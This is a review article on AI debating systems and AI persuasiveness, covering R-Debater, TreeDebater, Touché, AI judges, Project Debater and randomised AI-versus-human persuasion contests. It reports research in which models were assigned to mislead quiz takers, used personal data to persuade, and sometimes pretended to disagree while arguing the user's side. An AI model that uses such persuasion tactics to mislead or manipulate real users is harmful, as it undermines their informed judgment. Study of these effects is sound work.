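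During a debate, R-Debater finds stored speeches that share keywords with the current one and keeps those closest to it in meaning. It then averages the grades for each kind of reasoning across these speeches, counting a zero wherever a speech doesn't use that kind, and keeps the kinds that average above 2. For example, if five speeches have grades of 4, 4, 3, 0 and 0 for expert opinion, the average is 2.2 and the system keeps expert opinion. If only one of the five uses analogy, even an excellent grade of 4 brings the average to just 0.8, so the system drops analogy. The system therefore copies the kinds of reasoning that several speakers used well in similar debates and ignores those that only one speaker used well.

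Li and colleagues instruct another agent to rewrite the opponent's claims as short logical statements such as "Cause(A,B)", join them into a chain of reasoning and list the flaws. In one debate on whether society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture, the opponent argued that questioning existing systems would only cause disorder. The agent flagged this as a false dichotomy. R-Debater retrieved a story about employee feedback at the technology company Meituan and replied that constructive questioning helps organisations adapt. A further agent checks every draft for stance, relevance and type of reasoning, and sends back any that fail.

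The researchers tested R-Debater on 32 debates that weren't in its store. R-Debater and three competitors each wrote the next speech, and the researchers scored the speeches from 0 to 1 with an automatic measure called InspireScore. Then 20 members of a university debating association picked the speech they liked best. The automatic scores below are for versions that used GPT-4o.

| System | Facts | Logic | Overall score | Raters' choices |
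|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.226 | 0.940 | 0.641 | 7.9% |
| Model with simple retrieval | 0.609 | 0.939 | 0.770 | 0% |
| Agent4Debate, an earlier team of agents | 0.631 | 0.913 | 0.783 | 15.8% |
| R-Debater | 0.627 | 0.997 | 0.822 | 76.3% |

Simple retrieval, which adds the search results to the model's instructions, accounts for nearly all of R-Debater's advantage on facts over the model alone. Yet the student debaters never chose simple retrieval, and they sometimes chose the model alone, which the automatic measure had ranked last. That difference may be partly luck, since the percentages would fit a total of 38 choices, with three for the model alone. R-Debater's lead is too large to be luck, but the debaters were choosing the best speech, not reporting whether their opinions had changed.

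### Planning several replies ahead

TreeDebater borrows an idea from chess programs: judge a move by the opponent's best answer to it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, have it prepare a "rehearsal tree" for each main claim before the debate. The claim is the root, the likely objections branch off it, the answers to those objections branch off them, and so on. Each argument x starts with a strength f₀(x), based on how well it supports its own side and damages the argument it answers. TreeDebater then looks k replies ahead:

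fₖ(x) = f₀(x) − γ × (the highest fₖ₋₁ among the replies to x)

The factor γ discounts later replies, because the opponent may never make them.

In an invented example, the motion is to ban school uniforms and γ is 0.8. Claim A starts at 0.8, and the best objection to it has a strength of 0.7. Claim B starts at 0.6, but the best objection to it has a strength of only 0.1. If we look one reply ahead, A is worth 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24 and B is worth 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.52, so B is better. Now suppose A's side can answer the objection with a strength of 0.6. This cuts the objection to 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.22 and raises A to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.62. A is now better, if there is time to give the answer. TreeDebater therefore sets k by the number of speeches left.

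The starting strengths are rough estimates from two small models that the team trained to sort arguments into three levels of impact. The models were right 67 percent of the time for supporting arguments and 72 percent for attacks. Still, more than half of the moves available in the test debates were already in the trees. During the debate, a second tree records which claims each side has made and which are under attack. TreeDebater uses this tree to decide whether to make a new claim, strengthen an old one, attack, or answer an attack. It also converts each draft to audio to check that it fits the time limit.

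Wang and her co-authors recruited American listeners online and compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, running both on the same language model. In the first test, listeners heard part of a debate and then each system's version of the next speech. There were about 60 comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 66 with DeepSeek-V3. TreeDebater won 45 percent and lost 28 percent with Gemini, and won 50 percent and lost 20 percent with DeepSeek. The rest were ties. One listener who preferred Agent4Debate's rebuttal called TreeDebater's "too mean".

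In the second test, listeners voted before and after complete 20-minute debates. The researchers used four motions for Gemini and seven for DeepSeek, held each debate twice with the sides swapped, and had three listeners per debate. That makes 24 votes for Gemini and 42 for DeepSeek, although the paper's appendix gives 36 for each. With Gemini, 46 percent of votes moved toward TreeDebater and 13 percent toward Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the gap was smaller, at 40 percent to 30 percent, and listeners rated Agent4Debate's rebuttals and closing speeches as slightly more persuasive.

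On four of the seven motions in the DeepSeek debates, the same side won whichever system argued it. This was the side against on three motions and the side in favour on one. Wang and colleagues conclude that once both speakers are reasonably good, listeners go by their own beliefs about the motion more than by strategy. That is plausible, and the team had already left out the most polarising motions. But one side may have had better arguments, and three listeners per debate are too few to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a system's win rate depends heavily on which motions and sides it is assigned.

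### The Touché task

These systems are hard to compare because each team chose its own opponents and measure. Touché, an annual competition for argumentation software, tried to fix this in 2025 by giving all entrants the same task. Gohsen, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)*. Each system argued with a simulated user about 100 claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The system gave five replies per claim and could search 300,000 short arguments for material.

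The organisers' annotators checked each reply against four criteria adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Quantity requires at least one argument, but no more than one attack and one defence. Quality requires the reply to be based on the retrieved arguments. Relation requires it to fit the conversation, and Manner requires it to be clear and precise. The table shows the share of replies that met each criterion for four of the eight systems.

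| System | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 17% | 82% | 84% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 26% | 74% | 67% | 65% |
| Organisers' baseline | 35% | 100% | 32% | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41% | 31% | 87% | 9% | 42% |

The language models' replies fitted the conversation but mostly didn't stick to what the models had retrieved. The organisers' simple baseline scored 100 percent on Quality, as a program would if it just repeated a retrieved argument, but it fitted the conversation only a third of the time. It still beat five of the seven entries. Giving a model evidence evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, even when it is instructed to argue strictly from that evidence, as the top entry was.

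The organisers also found that systems tended to be wordy, sometimes conceded when the claim was hard to attack, and sometimes pretended to disagree while arguing for the user's side. The models in the competition date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. However, *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) lists four tasks for the following year's competition, none of them on debating.

### Can an AI judge stand in for people?

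AI judges decided DeepDebater's rounds and produced R-Debater's automatic scores, so both sets of results depend on how closely such judges match human judgment. The most favourable evidence comes from the old Project Debater ratings. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to rate 631 of the rated speeches, each already scored by 15 people. Some models agreed with individual human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. The stronger models also ranked the sources of the speeches much as people did, but they gave machine-written text far lower scores than people did. One gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points below the human average.

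The team then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five of its best AI judges rated these above the speeches by expert debaters. Some of the judges came from other companies, so a bias towards their own maker's models can't fully explain the result. But no people rated the new speeches. The judges could tell expert speeches from GPT-2's, but that is an easy distinction and doesn't establish that they can rank two polished speeches as people would.

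Human judges often disagree with one another. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a test in which two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56 percent of the time, while an AI judge matched the majority 72 percent of the time. A majority is easier to match than an individual because it evens out personal quirks. The researchers therefore also left out one person at a time and compared how often that person and the AI judge agreed with the remaining people. In 84 percent of these comparisons, the AI judge agreed with them at least as often as the person left out. An AI judge can thus be a reasonable substitute for an additional human rater.

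Touché also ran a contest for AI judges, which had to predict whether the annotators had approved each reply on each criterion. The organisers' baseline scored 0.67 on a measure that combines the share of good replies a judge approves with the share of its approvals that are right. It approved every good reply on every criterion, so it probably approved everything. The best submitted judge scored 0.64. AI judges did much worse on Quality, the criterion about evidence. Only about 24 percent of replies deserved approval on Quality, so about 24 percent of a random judge's approvals would have been right, compared with 15 to 20 percent of the AI judges' approvals.

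Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, looked into why, using the six models they had entered both as debaters and as judges. In one exchange on the topic "The Earth is not flat", the simulated user defended the round Earth. GPT-4.1 was supposed to disagree, but after remarking that photographs alone aren't proof, it gave more evidence that the Earth is round. Its reply was fluent, relevant and true, but argued for the wrong side. The annotators failed it on all four criteria, and all six AI judges passed it on all four. The judges' published prompt lists the topic, the argument and the reply but no retrieved passages. Some of the trouble with Quality may arise because the judges couldn't check replies against that evidence.

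More judges don't necessarily help. Miyaguchi and Johnston found that the six models' scores were closely correlated, especially within a company, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two Claude models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, likewise found that polling a judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. They also found that stronger judges are less biased toward longer answers and toward whichever answer comes first, but still show both biases. DeepDebater's three similar win rates are therefore less reassuring than they look, because the judges may all have been impressed by the same thing, such as the density of its evidence, which Gemini's written decisions often praised.

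*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether AI judges can predict a change of mind, which none of the tests above did. People who post on Change My View publicly mark the replies that persuade them. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to judge each reply separately while playing the part of the poster. The models' agreement with the posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Since half of the replies had succeeded, the best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters.

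The models made consistent mistakes, favoring replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded to new content and confident wording. Replies that relied on emotion alone were rare, but they persuaded 42 percent of the people and 24 percent of the models on average. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise or references to authorities. If a debating system cites a source for everything, an AI judge may therefore find its citations more persuasive than the audience does.

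The test is hard because each label records one person's reaction, and another person might have reacted differently to the same reply. Even a perfect reader of arguments would therefore fall well short of a kappa of 1. Some posters may also have changed their minds later in the conversation. But these reactions are what a developer needs to know about to tell whether a system persuades people. An AI judge is useful for catching a weak draft or showing that one version of a system writes better speeches than another, but estimating how many points opinions will move requires asking people.

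### Traceable evidence and representative evidence

DeepDebater's developers want every substantive claim to lead back to a card in the collection. An opponent can then look up the card and check the quotation, but the listener still doesn't learn what is in the other cards. Suppose four of 20 good studies of preschool and crime find a benefit. A speaker who cites only those four misleads the audience about the research, even when quoting them accurately and giving full references.

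This is more likely because, according to Roush and colleagues, debaters often write the tag first and then look for a source to fit it. The collection therefore records what debaters could use to win rounds on topics set for American schools and colleges. A card may appear in it hundreds of times because it wins, regardless of what other researchers think of the study. DeepDebater then selects again from hundreds of cards, choosing the one that best supports the point. A better search engine would make this problem worse because it would be more likely to find the one favourable study.

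The team has released a sample of 85,600 cards that a language model labeled for things like the author's credibility, method quality and sample size. These labels could help a system avoid weak studies, though no one has checked them against experts on a large scale. The label types the researchers list don't include whether other studies agree.

In the other systems, calling a reply "grounded" says even less about whether it is accurate. R-Debater retrieves from a store of tournament speeches, so its Meituan story can be traced to someone who told it in a debate and may have got it wrong. Touché's Quality criterion measures whether a reply is based on retrieved arguments, but the collection includes opinions, such as the claim that pineapple on pizza insults the dish's Italian origins.

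In a formal debate, the opposing team can search the same library as the first speaker and is expected to find the 16 studies that the speaker left out. A person chatting with a persuasive machine has no opposing team to find the evidence that the machine leaves out.

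## Debates staged before human audiences

In San Francisco on 11 February 2019, Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, who had won the European universities' championship in 2012 and reached the final of the world championship in 2016. IBM held the event with Intelligence Squared U.S., which stages public debates. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* puts the audience at about 800.

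### Preschool subsidies, February 2019

In its ten minutes of speaking, the machine cited research linking preschool to better health, higher incomes and less crime. It also argued that helping the poor was a matter of "basic human decency", a line that Synced (2019) says impressed many observers.

Natarajan replied that subsidies would do little about poverty or crime. He called them a "politically motivated giveaway to the middle class", whose children were probably in preschool already, and said that other programmes would achieve more. To answer him, the machine would have needed evidence on how many extra children a subsidy would reach, or a comparison with the other programmes, because a study showing that preschool helps children doesn't address these objections.

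The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and opposition rose. Slonim and colleagues report the first vote in *Nature*. Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, gives the second, and Synced reports the same rise in opposition.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
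| Against (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won, with a net movement of 17 points toward his side. The table shows this movement twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. VentureBeat (2019) took the two figures to mean that 17 percent of the audience had changed their minds in each direction, and so mistakenly described the result as an apparent draw.

Excluding undecided voters, support for preschool subsidies fell from 85.9 to 67.4 percent. This shift of 18.5 points was large even for a debate between people. Open to Debate (2022), formerly Intelligence Squared U.S., analyzed its past debates the same way and found an average shift of 10.3 points toward the winner.

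### Correcting for a lopsided start

Potash and Rumshisky (2017), who modelled Intelligence Squared debates with a neural network, defend scoring by vote swing as a natural way to allow for audiences that start out biased and for sides that are harder to argue. But when the first vote is lopsided, the rule favours the side with less initial support. In the debate between Project Debater and Natarajan, Project Debater could gain at most 21 points, while Natarajan could gain 87.

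The obvious correction is to divide each side's gain by the most it could have gained. Natarajan gained 17 of a possible 87 points, or 19.5 percent. Project Debater gained none of its possible 21 points and lost 17 of the 79 it started with, or 21.5 percent of its initial supporters. Dividing that loss by 21 instead gives −81 percent, which means little because the lost votes came from people who already agreed with Project Debater.

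Limited room to gain votes can't explain why the machine lost the debate, because it ended with fewer votes than it started with. But its large lead meant that it had many more supporters to lose than Natarajan did, which this correction doesn't account for. The totals also don't show who switched. Each row below would produce exactly the reported result, assuming the undecided voters stayed undecided.

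| Switched from for to against | Switched from against to for | Share of the other camp Natarajan won over | Share of the other camp the machine won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of the room | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 20.4% | 3.4% | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 8% | 32% | 62% |

In the second row, each speaker converts a quarter of the people who disagree with them. Natarajan still wins by 17 points, because a quarter of 79 is much more than a quarter of 13. The totals would look the same if a quarter of the voters had switched sides at random. In the last row, the machine is the more effective speaker, which seems unlikely after a loss this large, but the totals don't rule it out.

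*Winning a Debate*, an analysis of Intelligence Squared results, gives a similar but hypothetical example in which 36 percent of the motion's supporters and only 29 percent of its opponents switch sides, yet the official rule favours the supporters.

Counting each kind of switch would fix this part of the problem. To separate a speaker's skill from the strength of their assigned side, the organisers would also have to repeat the debate with the sides swapped, as in TreeDebater's tests. Dividing by the possible gain also treats everyone in the other camp as equally open to persuasion, but the few who oppose a popular policy may be the hardest to persuade.

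### Who taught the audience more

The audience also judged which debater had better enriched their knowledge of the topic. According to Felix, 58 percent chose Project Debater and 20 percent chose Natarajan. Synced gives almost the same figures.

Noam Slonim, who led the project, told Amer that in almost all of its debates the machine scored significantly higher than people when audiences were asked which side had enriched their knowledge more. One of these debates was in June 2018, when it argued for subsidizing space exploration against Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debate champion. Ovadia said the money had better uses, including scientific research on Earth, and the machine answered that the technological and economic benefits of space exploration outweighed them. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that most of the audience said in a snap poll that the machine had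 enriched their knowledge more.

According to Amer, the machine changed the stance of nine people in a debate on telemedicine and won the audience vote. Scientific American describes the machine's 2018 record as one win and one near tie.

A listener can learn more from one speaker and still vote for the other, for example by accepting every study about preschool but concluding that the money should be spent elsewhere. Natarajan was struck by how much information the machine could turn into an argument. iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* quotes him as saying that these skills could be "incredibly powerful" if a person used them more subtly.

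Still, the 58 percent measures how informed people felt, not what they had learned or whether it was true. Slonim also told Amer that he believed audiences regard data as reliable when a machine presents it. If he is right, part of the machine's lead came from being a machine, and it would have had that part even with worse evidence.

### A language model against twenty debaters

One debate can't show how a system compares with human debaters in general. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, therefore ran 100 debates between a language model and 20 experienced debaters. The debates were Oxford-style, with two sides arguing formally for and against a motion. Each debate had six turns. Five independent raters judged each anonymised debate, naming a winner and scoring the speakers from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

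The model won 51.2 percent of the time, which is consistent with 256 wins in 500 individual verdicts. If that is the sample, the margin of error is at least four points either way, and larger if raters of the same debate tended to agree. The model was therefore about level with its opponents as a group.

The model finished sixth of 21 debaters on average score, even though it did not win clearly more than half its debates. This may be because it generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Good presentation would raise an average over 11 qualities without necessarily winning the debate. The ranking is also rough, because each person debated only about five times if the researchers divided the debates evenly.

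Project Debater's audience had found it informative but voted for its opponent. This model's advantage was in how it expressed its points, and raters judged its evidence to be no better than people's.

The model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, nearly two years before the paper appeared. Much stronger models have come out since, so its parity with experienced debaters seems a poor guide to the limits of current models.

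Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own stance before and after the debate. Raters tended to move toward the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the model or a person. The speaker who argued better may have persuaded them, or they may have named as winner whoever they had come to agree with. Verdicts and changes of opinion were more closely related in this study than the rules of competitive debating would suggest.

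### Listeners who knew a speaker was an AI

Unlike the work above, de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, tested what happens when listeners don't realise that they are hearing a machine. They used 51 debates. A person argued with ChatGPT in ten and with GPT-4 Turbo, which had an added set of debating rules, in 28. In the other 13, two models with those rules argued with each other. The human debaters were amateurs who chose their own topics, preferably ones they felt strongly about. The topics ranged from "cats are better than dogs" to legalising cannabis in Britain.

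The rules came from a model of educational debate. They list the permitted moves, such as asserting a claim, asking for a reason or withdrawing a commitment, and restrict the replies to each. For instance, a debater who is asked whether a claim is true can only affirm it, deny it or decline to commit. The debating system also had to write an assessment of the opponent's position and strategy before choosing its own. At first it challenged nearly every statement, so the researchers limited its questions and added rules for conceding.

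Only 11 percent of the people who debated the rule-guided model said they had changed their minds. The figure for ChatGPT was 3 percent, which is odd because one person in ten debates would already be 10 percent. The paper also gives two different rates at which annotators judged people to have beaten the rule-guided model, 44 percent in one passage and 29 percent in another. These comparisons deserve little weight because of such inconsistencies.

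The researchers then turned every transcript into audio, using two similar male voices, so that polished typing wouldn't give the models an advantage. Fifteen listeners heard the recordings in three groups of five.

| Group | What the listeners knew | Reported changing their position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing about AI | 62.0% |
| B | At least one speaker was an AI, but not which | 34.1% |
| C | Which speakers were AI | 34.9% |

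Suspecting that an AI was taking part seems to have had the same effect as knowing which speaker it was. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models were about twice as persuasive when listeners didn't know about them. The listeners' comments fit this, since those who knew or suspected were more critical of the AI's arguments, although they usually still thought it was the better debater.

The percentages are much weaker evidence than they look, because each group's answers seem to come from only five people. All three percentages fit 255 answers per group, which is what five people would give if each heard all 51 debates. If three members of Group A behaved like the other groups and two said after every debate that they had changed their position, the group's figure would be about 61 percent. Two suggestible listeners could therefore account for almost the whole gap.

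The percentages also count any change of position, including a move toward the human speaker. No debate in the set was between two people, so there is no baseline for how often these listeners would have changed their minds anyway. In surveys taken before and after the debates, Group A's agreement with the topics changed only slightly in almost all debates. Groups B and C reported no change in these surveys, even though they claimed a change in a third of their answers to the other question. Disclosure may well make people more critical, but this experiment can't be used to determine by how much.

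### Does a persuasive debater need to understand?

de Wynter and Yuan also draw a broader conclusion, that a system can argue convincingly without knowing what it is talking about. They base this on a second test. Five professional annotators went through the transcripts and marked whether each argument had reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and consistent, how strong the argument was and who won. Four language models then did the same task. Their agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.6. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on the arguments.

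The models' judgments were also less consistent than people's. On average, the player a model gave the most points was its chosen winner 55 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people.

The models in the second test weren't the ones that had debated. The debaters were ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4, while the models compared with the annotators were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1. The researchers used different models so that none would favour its own text. That is sensible for a test of AI judges, but it leaves open whether the models that persuaded people understood the debates.

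It is also doubtful that the task measures understanding. The human annotators had a practice round, and the researchers used their feedback to revise the instructions. The annotators' agreement on who had won was only 0.41, but this doesn't show that they had failed to follow the debate. Phi-3.5's agreement with people was zero on three criteria, yet its points matched its chosen winner 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as the annotators' points matched theirs. Its understanding would therefore seem close to the annotators' if measured by consistency, but sometimes absent if measured by agreement.

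A fairer test would have the same model debate and then answer questions about the debate, such as which of its claims would fail if it gave up a particular premise. Human debaters would answer the same questions. If models that answered badly persuaded audiences as much as models that answered well, the conclusion would follow.

The conclusion may still be right. Project Debater is arguably better evidence for it, since it won over an audience in a debate about telemedicine without any component that followed the debate as a whole.

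### What an audience can and can't show

In a staged debate, a persuader has to deal with the best objection a trained opponent can find, which may never come up in a private conversation. Someone chatting with the machine about preschool subsidies might have heard the studies it cited and never thought to ask whether the money would mostly go to families who were already paying for preschool. Staged debates test whether a case still persuades people after they hear the reply, which matters for public issues where both sides get to speak.

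Listeners also differ from people who argue with a machine because they have no position to defend aloud. Slonim told Amer that in a free dialogue, confronting people with evidence to prove them wrong would probably just make them more defensive. In de Wynter and Yuan's study, listeners reported changing their minds far more often than the people who had argued with the models, though the people who argued had picked topics on which they already held strong views.

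But we can learn little about the wider public from the audiences so far. Fortune describes the 2019 crowd as journalists, technology insiders and software engineers at IBM's own conference. They may have come more to see the machine than to decide about preschools, and that interest could have affected their votes and their answers to the question about knowledge. Slonim acknowledges in *Project Debater*, a set of slides on the system, that even one debate before a large, impartial audience is complicated to produce, and that producing many is harder still.

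All 800 voters heard the same two speakers on the same motion, so a bigger crowd wouldn't have helped much. With 800 voters, chance alone would move a result by about three points, far less than the 17-point swing. Belluzzo and colleagues collected 500 verdicts, and de Wynter and Yuan's listeners gave about 765 answers, so the three studies gathered similar numbers of judgments but spread them very differently across debates. The 100 debates are the best guide to the model's debating skill because they average over many opponents. To measure how far a machine moves the public, researchers would need to choose listeners at random and have some of them hear two people debate the same motion instead.

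## Randomised contests between AI and human persuaders

Researchers have compared AI and human persuaders by randomly assigning each participant to one or the other in a private text conversation, which costs far less than a staged debate. Until 2025, the human persuaders were mostly ordinary people recruited online, and the results were mixed. In 2026, a much larger contest included champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and AI beat them too.

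### GPT-4 in ten-minute debates

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues held 600 short debates in which 900 Americans argued with either GPT-4 or one another. The 30 topics included whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Debaters had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. The software assigned the sides, so many people defended positions they didn't hold. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

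Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
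| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data did clearly better than people. It raised the odds by 81 percent, but the probability rose by less. If 40 out of 100 participants would end up on the opponent's side after debating a person, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 out of 100. The paper's headline figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, is the same result expressed as a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). It excludes cases where GPT-4 and the person were equally persuasive.

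The paper originally reported that GPT-4 with personal data also beat GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) traced this result to a calculation error. The corrected difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the personal data helped.

Participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, against every kind of opponent except GPT-4 with personal data. Defending a position may have made people believe in it more, an effect that GPT-4 with personal data had to overcome. People in ordinary conversations have no assigned side to defend.

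The human opponents had little reason to try hard, because they earned a flat €2.50 whether or not they persuaded anyone. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. People wrote more than GPT-4 did, whereas in the later contests the AI wrote more.

### Paid persuaders and a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Researchers often cite the paper under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, one of its lead authors. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader chatted with them and argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer.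 A control group of 180 people took the quiz alone.

| | Correct when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| No persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than the human persuaders did, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude was assigned to argue for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Both rates overstate the persuaders' influence, because some people would have chosen the assigned answer anyway. Even people who took the quiz alone got three in ten questions wrong.

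Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. Most of the fall came when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The rate for human persuaders barely fell in the same situation. Liu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that people can learn to discount a machine once they notice it is wrong. That is much harder on a policy question, where there is no answer to check it against.

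In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because the humans came from the earlier experiment.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. In the researchers' analysis, this difference in length may have accounted for about 4.8 points of Claude's lead, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. The evidence was clearer for words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", which Claude also used more and which accounted for about 1.4 points.

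### The average of seven studies

In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including the two contests above. On average, the models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 30, that would be a lead of 0.6 points, or about three points at the top of that range.

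The individual results varied a lot, and about 76 percent of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The meta-analysis tested three possible explanations: the model used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the subject. None explained the variation by itself, but a formula combining all three accounted for 82 percent of the real differences.

That 82 percent deserves little weight. The formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 12 results, and the meta-analysis warns of overfitting. The three factors are also hard to separate. For instance, every comparison that used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 tested a single message, while every comparison with Claude tested a conversation.

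The formula predicts the wrong winner for the quiz contest, which Claude won by more than seven points. Its baseline is 0.442, for a conversation about health with GPT-4, a combination that none of the studies tested. Subtracting 0.236 for using Claude and 0.271 for a subject other than health or politics gives −0.065, a narrow human win. The formula also predicts that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4.

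In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) explains the spread by arguing that newer studies find AI ahead because they test the best models in live conversation. He may be right about the models, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. But live conversation alone can't have been enough to put AI ahead. Nearly half of the 17,422 participants came from one study of live political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the formula gives almost exactly a tie for those conversations.

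### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger contest between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They reported it in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All were instructed to persuade mainly by giving information.

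Three of the contest's four experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. Each attitude score was the average of three answers on a 0–100 scale. Software randomly assigned persuadees to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the non-political control chat. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person.

The researchers made an unusual effort to find good human persuaders. They held a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed in four rounds over three weeks, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

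| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
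| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to AI, so someone half as persuasive as AI earned £7.50. The best four persuaders in each of the three expert groups also won prizes of £250 to £1,000, while the top tenth of the random laypeople got £10. The debaters voted on which policy proposals everyone would argue for, and chose the ones they expected to argue most persuasively.

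AI's effect was about 13 points. Elite debaters did 3.6 points better than random laypeople, so years of competitive debating made less difference than replacing a debater with AI. The canvassers, who had persuaded strangers for a living, did no better than the tournament winners.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect. Their main method pulls each estimate toward the group average, because each person had too few conversations to give a precise result. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, well below AI's. This method makes it hard for anyone to stand out, but the raw results don't reveal an exceptional persuader either. Three of the 318 estimates were above AI's average by more than the usual threshold for chance, whereas chance alone should have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as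 AI.

AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. The views of people who already agree can't shift as far towards agreement, so even a much better persuader can gain little.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written.

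The debaters started to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19 percent longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54 percent. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

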